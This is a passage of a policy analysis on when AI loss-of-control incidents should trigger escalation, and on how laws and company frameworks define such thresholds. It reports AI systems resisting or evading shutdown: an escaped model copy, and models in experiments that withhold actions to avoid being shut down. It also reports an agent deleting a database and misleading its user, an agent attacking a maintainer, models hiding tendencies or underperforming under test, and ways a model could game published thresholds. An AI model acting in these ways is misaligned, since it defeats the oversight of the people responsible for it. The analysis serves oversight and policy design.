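| 1 | Was AI a causal factor? | If not, no action |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | Always yes, since no field is excluded |
| 3 | Does it meet an immediate trigger? | If so, escalate |
| 4 | Is it part of a pattern? | If so, assess the combined harm |
| 5 | Is the harm severe or catastrophic? | If so, escalate |
| 6 | Does its spread require international coordination? | If so, escalate, or in milder cases alert |
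| 7 | Does irreversible harm affect other countries? | If so, escalate |
| 8 | Did a near miss reveal a serious weakness that others may share? | If so, alert; if not, no action |

Criteria 1 and 2 are *gateway filters* that remove irrelevant incidents. If officials are unsure whether AI was involved, they keep the case open while they investigate.

The *immediate triggers* in criterion 3 apply before anyone has confirmed harm. One is expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Another is the theft or escape of a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) when nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained. The last is a developer's lack of a "confirmed ability to intervene, correct, or shut down" a system. Gomez and colleagues justify these exceptions on the grounds that there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely,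 and nobody can see both the danger and its effects. For example, a developer might know that its model has escaped but not what the copy is doing. Global health rules have a similar list that requires countries to report any case of smallpox, however mild the outbreak looks.

Criterion 4 groups incidents that share a cause, such as the same faulty component or the same behaviour in different models. It groups them only if they occur within 30 to 90 days of each other, depending on the type of cause. For *severity*, at least one category of harm must reach one of the top two of five levels. For *spread*, officials check whether harm has reached a second country. If it hasn't, they check whether it is still growing, could cross a border, and would need action abroad to contain.

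### What the tests found

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five ended in escalation, two in alerts and three in no action. The criteria worked well for distinct events with an identifiable cause, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude. Once the researchers assessed them together, the criteria also caught a large number of sexualised deepfakes that were each minor on the scale.

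The published criteria do not exclude any field, but the researchers discarded a case about Israeli targeting systems because it was military. They acknowledge that it would have been the most severe incident in the set, and suggest a way to refer such cases elsewhere.

Definitions were weakest for large-scale manipulation, psychological harm and loss of control. This affects which dangers people notice, because officials can write a trigger only for something they can define. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend adopting imperfect working definitions now and refining them with use.

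Only one of the ten incidents tested loss of control. In that case, an agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its change to the matplotlib software library. Gomez and colleagues classed it as an alert, partly because the "developer could still intervene". But they also report that nobody had identified the agent's operator or the underlying model. If nobody knows who is responsible for an agent, it is hard to see how anyone has *confirmed* that they can stop it. Someone applying the same rule more strictly would have escalated the case.

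### The escaped copy

On day 1 of the escaped-copy case, the developer's shutdown command fails and the company that owns the servers doesn't answer the phone. AI is clearly the cause, so the case passes the gateway filters. The developer has no confirmed way to shut the copy down, so officials escalate at once. They don't have to wait for harm or estimate how long the copy will run.

The outcome is less obvious if the other company answers the phone in the first hour and promises to switch the servers off that evening. The developer still can't stop the copy on its own, but the other company can. If officials decide this counts as a confirmed ability, they move on to the later criteria. The stolen computing time is worth far too little to count as severe. If the servers are abroad, containment needs action in another country, and the case may escalate because of its spread. If they are in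 the same country, the case would probably end with an alert or no action.

The immediate trigger for lost control is also too broad, because it has no minimum level of capability. A student's tiny model running on a forgotten server would qualify. Read literally, the trigger also covers almost any incident with an open-weight model, because the developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. It would be better to ask whether *anyone* with authority over the computers has confirmed that they can stop the system. Officials could escalate at once if no one had and the model was capable enough to do serious damage.

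The other test cases show how differently the two schemes work.

| Case | Institute's scale | International framework |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Level 3 or 4, depending on the reading | No action, unless it is part of a serious pattern |
| Escaped copy | Level 4, if the copy resists shutdown | Escalation on day 1 |
| Benefits office | No clear indicator | No action, unless wrongful rejections cause severe harm |
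| Loyal AI | No indicator, because the systems obey | Escalation if the harm to rights is severe |

In the loyal-AI case, however, the government that would normally contact other countries is the one responsible, so someone else would have to warn them.

### What an alarm is worth

Gomez and colleagues recognise that escalating on weak evidence can cause needless disruption and reduce trust in the process, while waiting can let avoidable harm spread. Neither they nor the institute gives a false-alarm rate, but an invented example shows why one matters.

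Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a dangerous loss of control. An alarm catches 80% of dangerous situations, but it also sounds in 5% of the years without one. In 10,000 such years, 100 would be dangerous and the alarm would sound in 80 of them. It would also sound in 495 of the 9,900 safe years. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore:

80 / (80 + 495) ≈ 14%

The figure is much lower than most people would guess for an alarm that catches 80% of dangers, because safe years are so common that even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

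An alarm that is probably false can still justify action. A response is worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

chance of danger × loss averted if the danger is real > cost of the response

If there is a 14% chance that the emergency is real, a response is worth its cost only if it would avert a loss more than about seven times as large (1 / 0.139 ≈ 7.2). In a real emergency, a $20,000 search of other companies' servers would therefore need to avert about $144,000 of damage, and closing a cloud region at a cost of $50 billion would need to avert about $360 billion.

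| What changes | Chance that an alarm is real | Loss averted must exceed the cost by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14% | 7 |
| The alarm catches every danger | 17% | 6 |
| False alarms fall from 5% to 1% of safe years | 45% | 2 |
| The yearly chance of danger is 0.1% instead of 1% | 1.6% | 63 |

Reducing false alarms increases an alarm's credibility far more than catching the last few missed dangers does. The last row is the most difficult because nobody knows the yearly chance of danger. Two experts who agree about how well an alarm works could therefore still disagree about whether to act on it.

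A cheap second check helps with this. If it has the same error rates as the first alarm and its errors are independent, the chance of danger rises from 14% after the first alarm to 72% after both. It is therefore sensible to save the logs, call the server company and run another check before shutting down anything expensive. But if both alarms rely on the same monitoring software, the second may repeat the first one's mistake. The same problem arises when one hidden error sets off three indicators.

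False alarms also become more likely as the number of alarms grows. One alarm that sounds falsely in 5% of safe years will do so about once every 20 years, which seems tolerable. If 50 countries each had their own alarm with that error rate, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a safe year would be 92%, and officials would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

The calculation leaves out that waiting may make the danger harder to stop. Gomez and colleagues draw on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that when harm may be irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, it can be worth giving something up to keep options open. If an escaped model could make further copies within a day, officials may have to act before the second check is finished.

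### When to lower a level

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give no rule for lowering a level. Read literally, their scale can never return to Level 0, because that level requires that nobody has observed an indication, even in research, and published experiments don't disappear. A scale that only goes up eventually stops being informative. Counting only indications from the past year, for example, would let the level fall.

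Gomez and colleagues start high and work down. When officials first assess an incident, they use the worst estimate of irreversible harm that fits the early reports, and they keep severity provisionally high until they can rule that harm out. They then check recovery in a fixed order:

- whether somebody can halt the process causing harm, which they can often tell within hours
- whether the responsible people can direct, modify or shut down the system again, which may take days or weeks to establish
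- whether the earlier technical state can be restored, which may take months
- whether institutions and public trust can recover, which may take years

The order matters because nobody can repair a system they can't direct. If control is permanently lost, the framework treats everything that follows as irreversible too.

In the escaped-copy case, officials could reduce the escalation to an alert on day 10, once the servers are off and a search has found no other copies. They could end the alert if another 30 days pass with no trace of the model. If a copy is found on day 25, they should reopen the old case rather than start a new one. Gomez and colleagues found that their framework lacks a rule for reopening cases. Investigators linked some incidents in a Russian influence campaign months or years after they happened, when the time limits for grouping them had expired.

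Separate thresholds for raising and lowering a warning level keep it from changing back and forth when an indicator fluctuates slightly. For example, a regulator might raise the level when agents ignore stop commands in 20 of every million sessions, but lower it only after the rate has stayed below 10 per million for three months. With a single threshold of 20, a rate that moved between 19 and 21 every few weeks would change the level each time.

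A lack of reported incidents is good evidence for lowering a warning level only if people are monitoring for them. Verma argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. A regulator that lowers a level should therefore state how many systems it was monitoring and whether that number had fallen.

Some harms never stop, so an alarm triggered by any occurrence would sound constantly. For example, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of serious mental health risks. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which accept that some fraud will always occur and escalate only when losses exceed an agreed range. The benefits office could do the same with the share of deliberate errors that its officials miss. The starting range must be acceptable, though, because a bad but stable situation would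 never set off the alarm.

### Gaming a published threshold

Once people know where a threshold is, they can arrange to stay below it. Under the institute's scale, a company could call a widely used product a "research preview" so that its failures looked like research findings. Under the international framework, it could split one large failure into several small ones, or report the last one just after the time limit for grouping them. It could also run a shutdown drill on a single idle server and count that as confirmation that it can shut down a model.

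The easiest way for a company to stay below a warning threshold is to avoid monitoring for incidents. Gomez and colleagues point out that for most kinds of AI incident, developers are almost the only people who can see the early signs, and they have the least incentive to report them. A company with excellent monitoring could end up at a higher warning level than a careless competitor because it detects more. Regulators can reduce this problem by judging companies on how much they monitor as well as on what they find.

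Others may want the warning level raised. A government might want emergency powers, and a company might exaggerate an incident to get a rival's model withdrawn. Requiring logs that outsiders can check makes both kinds of manipulation harder.

AI models may also game a threshold, even without a plan to escape. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments by Palisade Research in which models changed or withheld actions to avoid being shut down, scored lower or judged "do-not-deploy". A model whose training data included the institute's scale could use the information that three indicators count for more than two. There is no evidence yet that a model has done so, but developers could produce much the same result by accident. If they train a model until it stops showing an indicator, they may remove the tendency or only teach the model to hide it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an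 experiment in which safety training sometimes taught the model to hide the tendency.

Keeping thresholds secret would make them harder to game, but other countries couldn't adopt them and the public couldn't tell whether officials had ignored them. A reasonable compromise is to publish the conditions for each level but not the test scenarios or inspection dates. Random checks of logs from real use would also make gaming harder, because neither the company nor the model could predict which sessions inspectors would read.

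Human judgement can catch some of what fixed rules miss. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA proposes a council that would look for the most dangerous plausible explanation of the available signals. After each meeting, the council would write a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario. A company would find it harder to stay just below the council's threshold, because the council could change its mind. But a group that always looks for the most dangerous explanation will raise many false alarms, and if its assessments stay classified, outsiders won't be able to count them. The council could address this by attaching a probability to each warning and publishing its record after a few years.

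## Writing thresholds into law and company policy

A warning level is only advice until a law or company policy attaches a duty to it. An enforceable duty needs a written condition, someone to judge whether events meet it, a required action and a deadline. Legislators and companies have defined these four parts very differently.

| Text | Status, December 2026 | Condition | Who judges | What must follow, and when |
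|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In force, but voluntary | A "serious incident" | The developer, with the EU's AI Office checking | First report in 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | The developer | Report in 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, starts 1 January 2027 | Close to California's | The developer | Report in 72 hours |
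| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Proposed | Training used more than 10²⁶ operations | The US Secretary of Energy | Government testing before release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | The system shows any of six "precursor" traits | A new federal department | Nobody may build, own, fund or use it |

Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

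### Laws that require a report

Companies that sign the EU Code agree to set levels of acceptable risk in advance, to release a model only if it stays within them, and to send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. They also agree to report serious incidents within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A model that copies its own weights out of the company counts as a cybersecurity breach, so companies must report it sooner than a death. This makes sense if the reports are meant to prompt an emergency response, because an escaped model may still be spreading.

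California's law takes the opposite approach. SB 53 was the first US state law specifically about the safety of the most advanced models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The findings at the start of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) list loss of control among the catastrophic risks that malfunctions could pose. But the law defines a critical safety incident as one of four things:

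- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

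The injury condition was deliberate. An analysis for the California Assembly describes amendments that narrowed some categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm".

Lawyers' summaries don't always include this requirement of death or injury. ZwillGen, a law firm, lists losing control of the system as a separate outcome alongside death and serious injury, which would make it reportable even if nobody was hurt. Another firm, Goodwin (2025), quotes the clause on stolen weights with its requirement of death or injury. A compliance officer who relied on ZwillGen's summary would report the escaped copy at once, even though the statute might not require it.

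Only the fourth category can apply before anybody has suffered harm, and it covers only deception of the developer, whereas the agent in the database case misled a user, Jason Lemkin. The law does give officials some information earlier. Every three months, large developers must send the state's emergency office an assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

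SB 53 nearly included a more direct measure of control. Another California Assembly analysis describes committee amendments that would have required developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The final law has no such requirement, which is a pity because an inspector could have checked the answer with a drill.

New York's law also became narrower. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 counted the "escape" of a model's weights as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought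 it into line with California's law. The amended law kept New York's faster deadline but dropped the wording that best fitted the escaped copy.

An incident report in New York must give the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. The detail about internal use is useful because many recent incidents began inside AI companies. The state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, which could clarify what counts as losing control.

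### A list that covers almost everything

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal put a much broader definition in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. An AI system creates a "loss-of-control scenario" if it does any one of seven things:

- behaves contrary to its instructions or programming
- deviates from rules that its designers or operators set
- alters its rules or safety limits without authorisation
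- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals its designers or operators didn't intend
- subverts oversight or shutdown
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity

Only the last item requires harm. A chatbot that writes 140 words when its user asked for 100 has behaved contrary to its instructions and therefore meets the first condition. So does a spam filter that blocks a message it should have let through.

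The bill would have the Energy Department test advanced systems and collect data on how likely these scenarios are, but it wouldn't require anybody to report them. Developers that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a system would have to take part and hand over its code, training data and weights on request. Those that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day and could not release the system.

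The bill requires developers to take part in testing before release but doesn't require their models to pass, so a developer that cooperated could still release a model that had failed every test. The list is therefore less of a risk to developers than it appears, but it could harm them if a later law copied it and attached penalties. The Secretary of Energy would have 360 days after enactment to recommend permanent rules to Congress.

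Even for research, a single rate of "loss-of-control scenarios" would be nearly meaningless if it combined overlong answers with sabotage. Testers could instead publish a separate rate for each of the seven items. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill since the day the senators introduced it, when it was referred to a committee.

### Banning traits before they cause harm

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It defines superintelligence partly by comparison with human abilities and partly by what a system could do to people. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for instance by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

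The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, which it defines as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six such traits and that having any one of them is enough for a system to be banned. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

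Separately, the bill would pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the Hawley-Blumenthal figure. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

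Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would punish people for what a system might do rather than for harm it has done, and that it would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. It also points out that the sponsors described current models as able to hack into computers and automate AI research, so by their own account today's leading models already exceed the threshold.

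Supporters may see that as the purpose of the bill. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Sanders wants to "slow it down" and that several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill. But this defends the pause better than the ban on traits, because the pause would end once there were rules, while a system with a banned trait would stay illegal. The capacity to deceive is an especially poor trait to ban permanently, because a model that can play poker or write a convincing villain already has it. A ban on models that deceive the people overseeing them would be easier to defend and closer to what the sponsors fear.

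### What companies have promised

Five large developers have frameworks that address loss of control or abilities that could lead to it. Each company assesses its own models, and most of the commitments in these frameworks apply when a company is about to release a model.

| Company and version | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model is aware enough of its situation, and stealthy enough, that the company can't rule out its significantly undermining human control | Extra safeguards, such as automated monitoring of the model's reasoning |
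| xAI, August 2025 | The model lies in at least half of the cases on an honesty test called MASK | The model doesn't meet the company's standard for release |
| Meta, April 2026 | The model has the autonomous abilities or hazardous tendencies needed for a loss-of-control scenario | Safeguards before release |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | The company relies heavily on models that have wide access and could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a catastrophe | Published risk reports every three to six months |
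| OpenAI, April 2025 | The model helps researchers as much as a skilled mid-career assistant would ("high"), or fully automates AI research ("critical") | Safeguards before release, and at "critical" during development too |

xAI's rule is the easiest to check and probably the weakest. A model that lied in 49% of cases would pass, and a model can be honest in a test without being easy to shut down. Google DeepMind's condition is much harder to measure, but it puts the burden of proof in a better place. If researchers can't tell whether a model could undermine control, the company has to act as though it could.

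Anthropic's condition is unusual because it depends partly on the company's own behaviour. The same model could cross the threshold after staff gave it more access. But in the 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic also dropped an earlier commitment to stop training if the required safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI sets a threshold for AI that improves AI, but not for the ability to undermine safeguards, which it lists as a subject for research.

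State laws give these promises some legal force. In California, large developers must publish a framework and may not lie about whether they comply with it. New York will require them to "implement, publish, and adhere to" theirs, according to Davis Polk, a law firm. But a California developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version within 30 days. A company could therefore legally raise a threshold that its next model was about to cross, as long as it explained why.

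### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, has asked Congress for stricter rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI without people), and pacing the most advanced development. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

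The waiting period is a new kind of threshold because it would apply whenever a model was much stronger than the last one, whether or not it had misbehaved. It would give people time to examine the model before it changed its successor. A law would have to define "much stronger", and any test score used to define it would give companies a reason to release several small improvements instead of one large one.

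The proposals had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture", an accusation that a leading company wants rules that suit it better than its competitors or the public. Noah (2026), writing from the other side of politics in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, raised a similar worry about Amodei's September essay. Noah argued that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it.

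Compliance costs could favor large companies. If a set of audits costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion but 20% for one with sales of $100 million. Exemptions reduce the problem, and California applies its strictest requirements only to developers with revenue above $500 million. The effect of a waiting period is harder to predict. A waiting period only for models that set a new record would slow the leader and help rivals catch up, but one for every large improvement would delay rivals too, and the leader would keep its lead.

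Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. This objection is stronger against voluntary promises than against the November proposals for binding law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei himself warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves.

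The questions used to study captured laws also apply here. An interested company wrote the first draft, which is a reason for suspicion, but the draft is public and Congress can refuse it. Who would gain depends on details that legislators haven't written yet, including where the exemptions start and who chooses the evaluators. Anthropic's support for embedded evaluators is not a good reason to reject them, but it would be equally mistaken to let Anthropic choose them.

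### The four cases under each text

| Text | Database | Escaped copy | Benefits office | Loyal AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | No, the harm is too small | Yes, report in five days | No | Possibly, as serious harm to fundamental rights |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | No, nobody was injured | Only after injury or catastrophe, unless the model deceived its developer | No | No, because a person directs the AI |
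| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | On the list, but no report | On the list, but no report | Arguable | Not on the list, but perhaps an "erosion of civil liberties" |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, if the agent showed a capacity to deceive | Probably, because of what the model can do | Only if the underlying model has a banned trait | Only if the model is banned anyway |
| Company frameworks | No | Probably a reason to review the model | No | No |

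Both bills would cover the database case, but for different reasons. The agent ignored its instructions, which is one of the behaviors on the Hawley-Blumenthal list. The Sanders-Casar bill would apply to the agent's capabilities, so the agent would have been just as illegal if it had never deleted anything. Neither state law would apply, even if someone had been injured and sued Replit, unless Replit had also developed the underlying model. The developers of the largest models have the duty to report, but many accidents happen at companies that build products on top of those models.

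The *escaped copy* shows how much the injury condition matters. Under the EU Code, the developer would have to report the escape within five days of learning of it. In California and New York, the model could run for all ten days, and the developer might never have to report the escape.

At the *benefits office*, the software does what its designers intended, so there is no malfunction to report. A lawyer could argue that the Hawley-Blumenthal item on operating beyond the intended scope applies, because the ministry bought the software to advise officials and it now decides most disputed claims in practice. But officials let this happen, and the software didn't change.

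The EU AI Act's rules for *high-risk* systems fit much better. They cover systems that assess people's eligibility for public benefits, and they require effective human oversight. The people overseeing such a system must be able to override it and must be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The rules apply because of how an office uses the software, regardless of how powerful the model is or whether it follows instructions. The EU has moved to delay them until December 2027.

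The *loyal-AI case* is largely missing from these texts because most of them protect the people who operate AI from the AI. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill could cover some instances because it counts deviation from rules set by "designers or operators", whose rules can conflict. If a developer had trained its model to refuse unlawful orders and the model obeyed one from the head of government, it would have deviated from its designer's rules, but the same act would not qualify if the developer had never set such a rule.

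Thresholds would also be hard to enforce against the government itself. The Sanders-Casar bill would create a cabinet department, which would answer to the president. If the president misused obedient AI, the department would have to act against its own superior. California's definition of catastrophic risk exempts lawful activity by the federal government. An unlawful order wouldn't be exempt, but a court might take months to rule that it was unlawful.

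### How broad the wording should be

Broad wording helps because investigators rarely know at first which small failures matter. A rule that covered only serious losses would have missed the early signs of many industrial accidents. Broad wording also leaves a company less room to argue that an event doesn't count.

If every report under a broad rule could lead to a fine or a headline about lost control, companies might monitor so little that the regulator learned less than it would have from a narrower rule. That loss of quality is a more serious problem than the volume of reports, which is the usual objection. According to news reports in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of internal episodes. If companies had to report 30,000 a year and each took an official an hour to read, the work would need about 18 full-time staff, which a government could afford.

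Narrow wording is easier to enforce and fairer to the accused. Death and injury leave evidence that a court can examine, and few people would dispute that they matter. But a rule that applies only after *irreversible* loss of control would take effect late and, worse, a developer could truthfully deny that the condition had been met as long as any method of regaining control remained untried. An injury can at least be dated, although it too may happen long after people could easily have stopped the system.

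The sensible solution is to use broader wording for lighter duties. A draft set of rules might work like this:

| Duty | Condition | Which test cases it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a log that inspectors can read | A system in real use acts against an explicit instruction | Database, escaped copy |
| Report within 72 hours | A stop command fails, and nobody entitled to stop the system can confirm that they are able to | Escaped copy |
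| Obey an official order to shut down or disconnect | The reporting condition holds, and the system could do serious damage | Escaped copy, if the model is capable enough |

The database case would produce a log entry and no penalty, which seems about right for a deletion that one person repaired. The escaped-copy case would produce a report within three days, without anyone having to predict how long the copy would run. The test refers to a failed command, so it doesn't require a judgement about the model's intentions. Its weakness is the word "confirm". A developer might claim to have control without trying to use it, so a regulator would need to require a drill.

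### Capability, harm or structure

These draft rules would still not cover the benefits office or the loyal-AI case, where nobody has issued a stop command. Whether a rule covers them depends on what kind of threshold legislators choose.

*Capability* thresholds are the only ones that can stop a dangerous model before anyone uses it. They suit dangers where even one failure would be unacceptable, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. But having a capable model is not an offence, and most people who have one will do nothing harmful with it. Legislators often use training computation as a rough proxy for capability because regulators can verify it from company records. Better training methods can produce the same capabilities with less computation, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the models it was meant to cover. A threshold based on capability tests avoids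 this problem, but a model may underperform if it detects that it is being tested.

*Harm* thresholds interfere least with useful work, and they give victims something definite to prove in court. They suit dangers that are limited and repairable, where society can learn from the first few cases. They do not cover an AI copy that has done no damage yet, or people who have lost power without losing money. For example, a head of government who used obedient AI to ignore the courts might not injure anyone for years.

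*Structural* thresholds apply to the arrangement of power around a system, such as a working off switch, an appeal that reaches someone with authority, or a required number of people in a decision. They can apply even when the AI works perfectly, so they fit the benefits office best. A law could require the ministry to suspend the software if officials caught fewer than, say, 85% of errors planted to test them. These arrangements are also usually easier to inspect than a model's goals. But such rules slow work down, even in offices where the AI makes fewer mistakes than the people checking it, so legislators would need to reserve them for decisions that people have a strong claim to contest.

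For the loyal-AI case, the rule would have to protect officials' ability to refuse particular actions. A legislature could forbid the government from using AI to carry out an arrest, a payment or a military order that the law assigns to a named official, unless that official has agreed to it. The official would need protection from dismissal, and the log would have to go to a court or parliamentary committee that the head of government doesn't control. The rule would have to become law before the systems arrived, because a leader who could already govern without those officials would have little reason to sign it.
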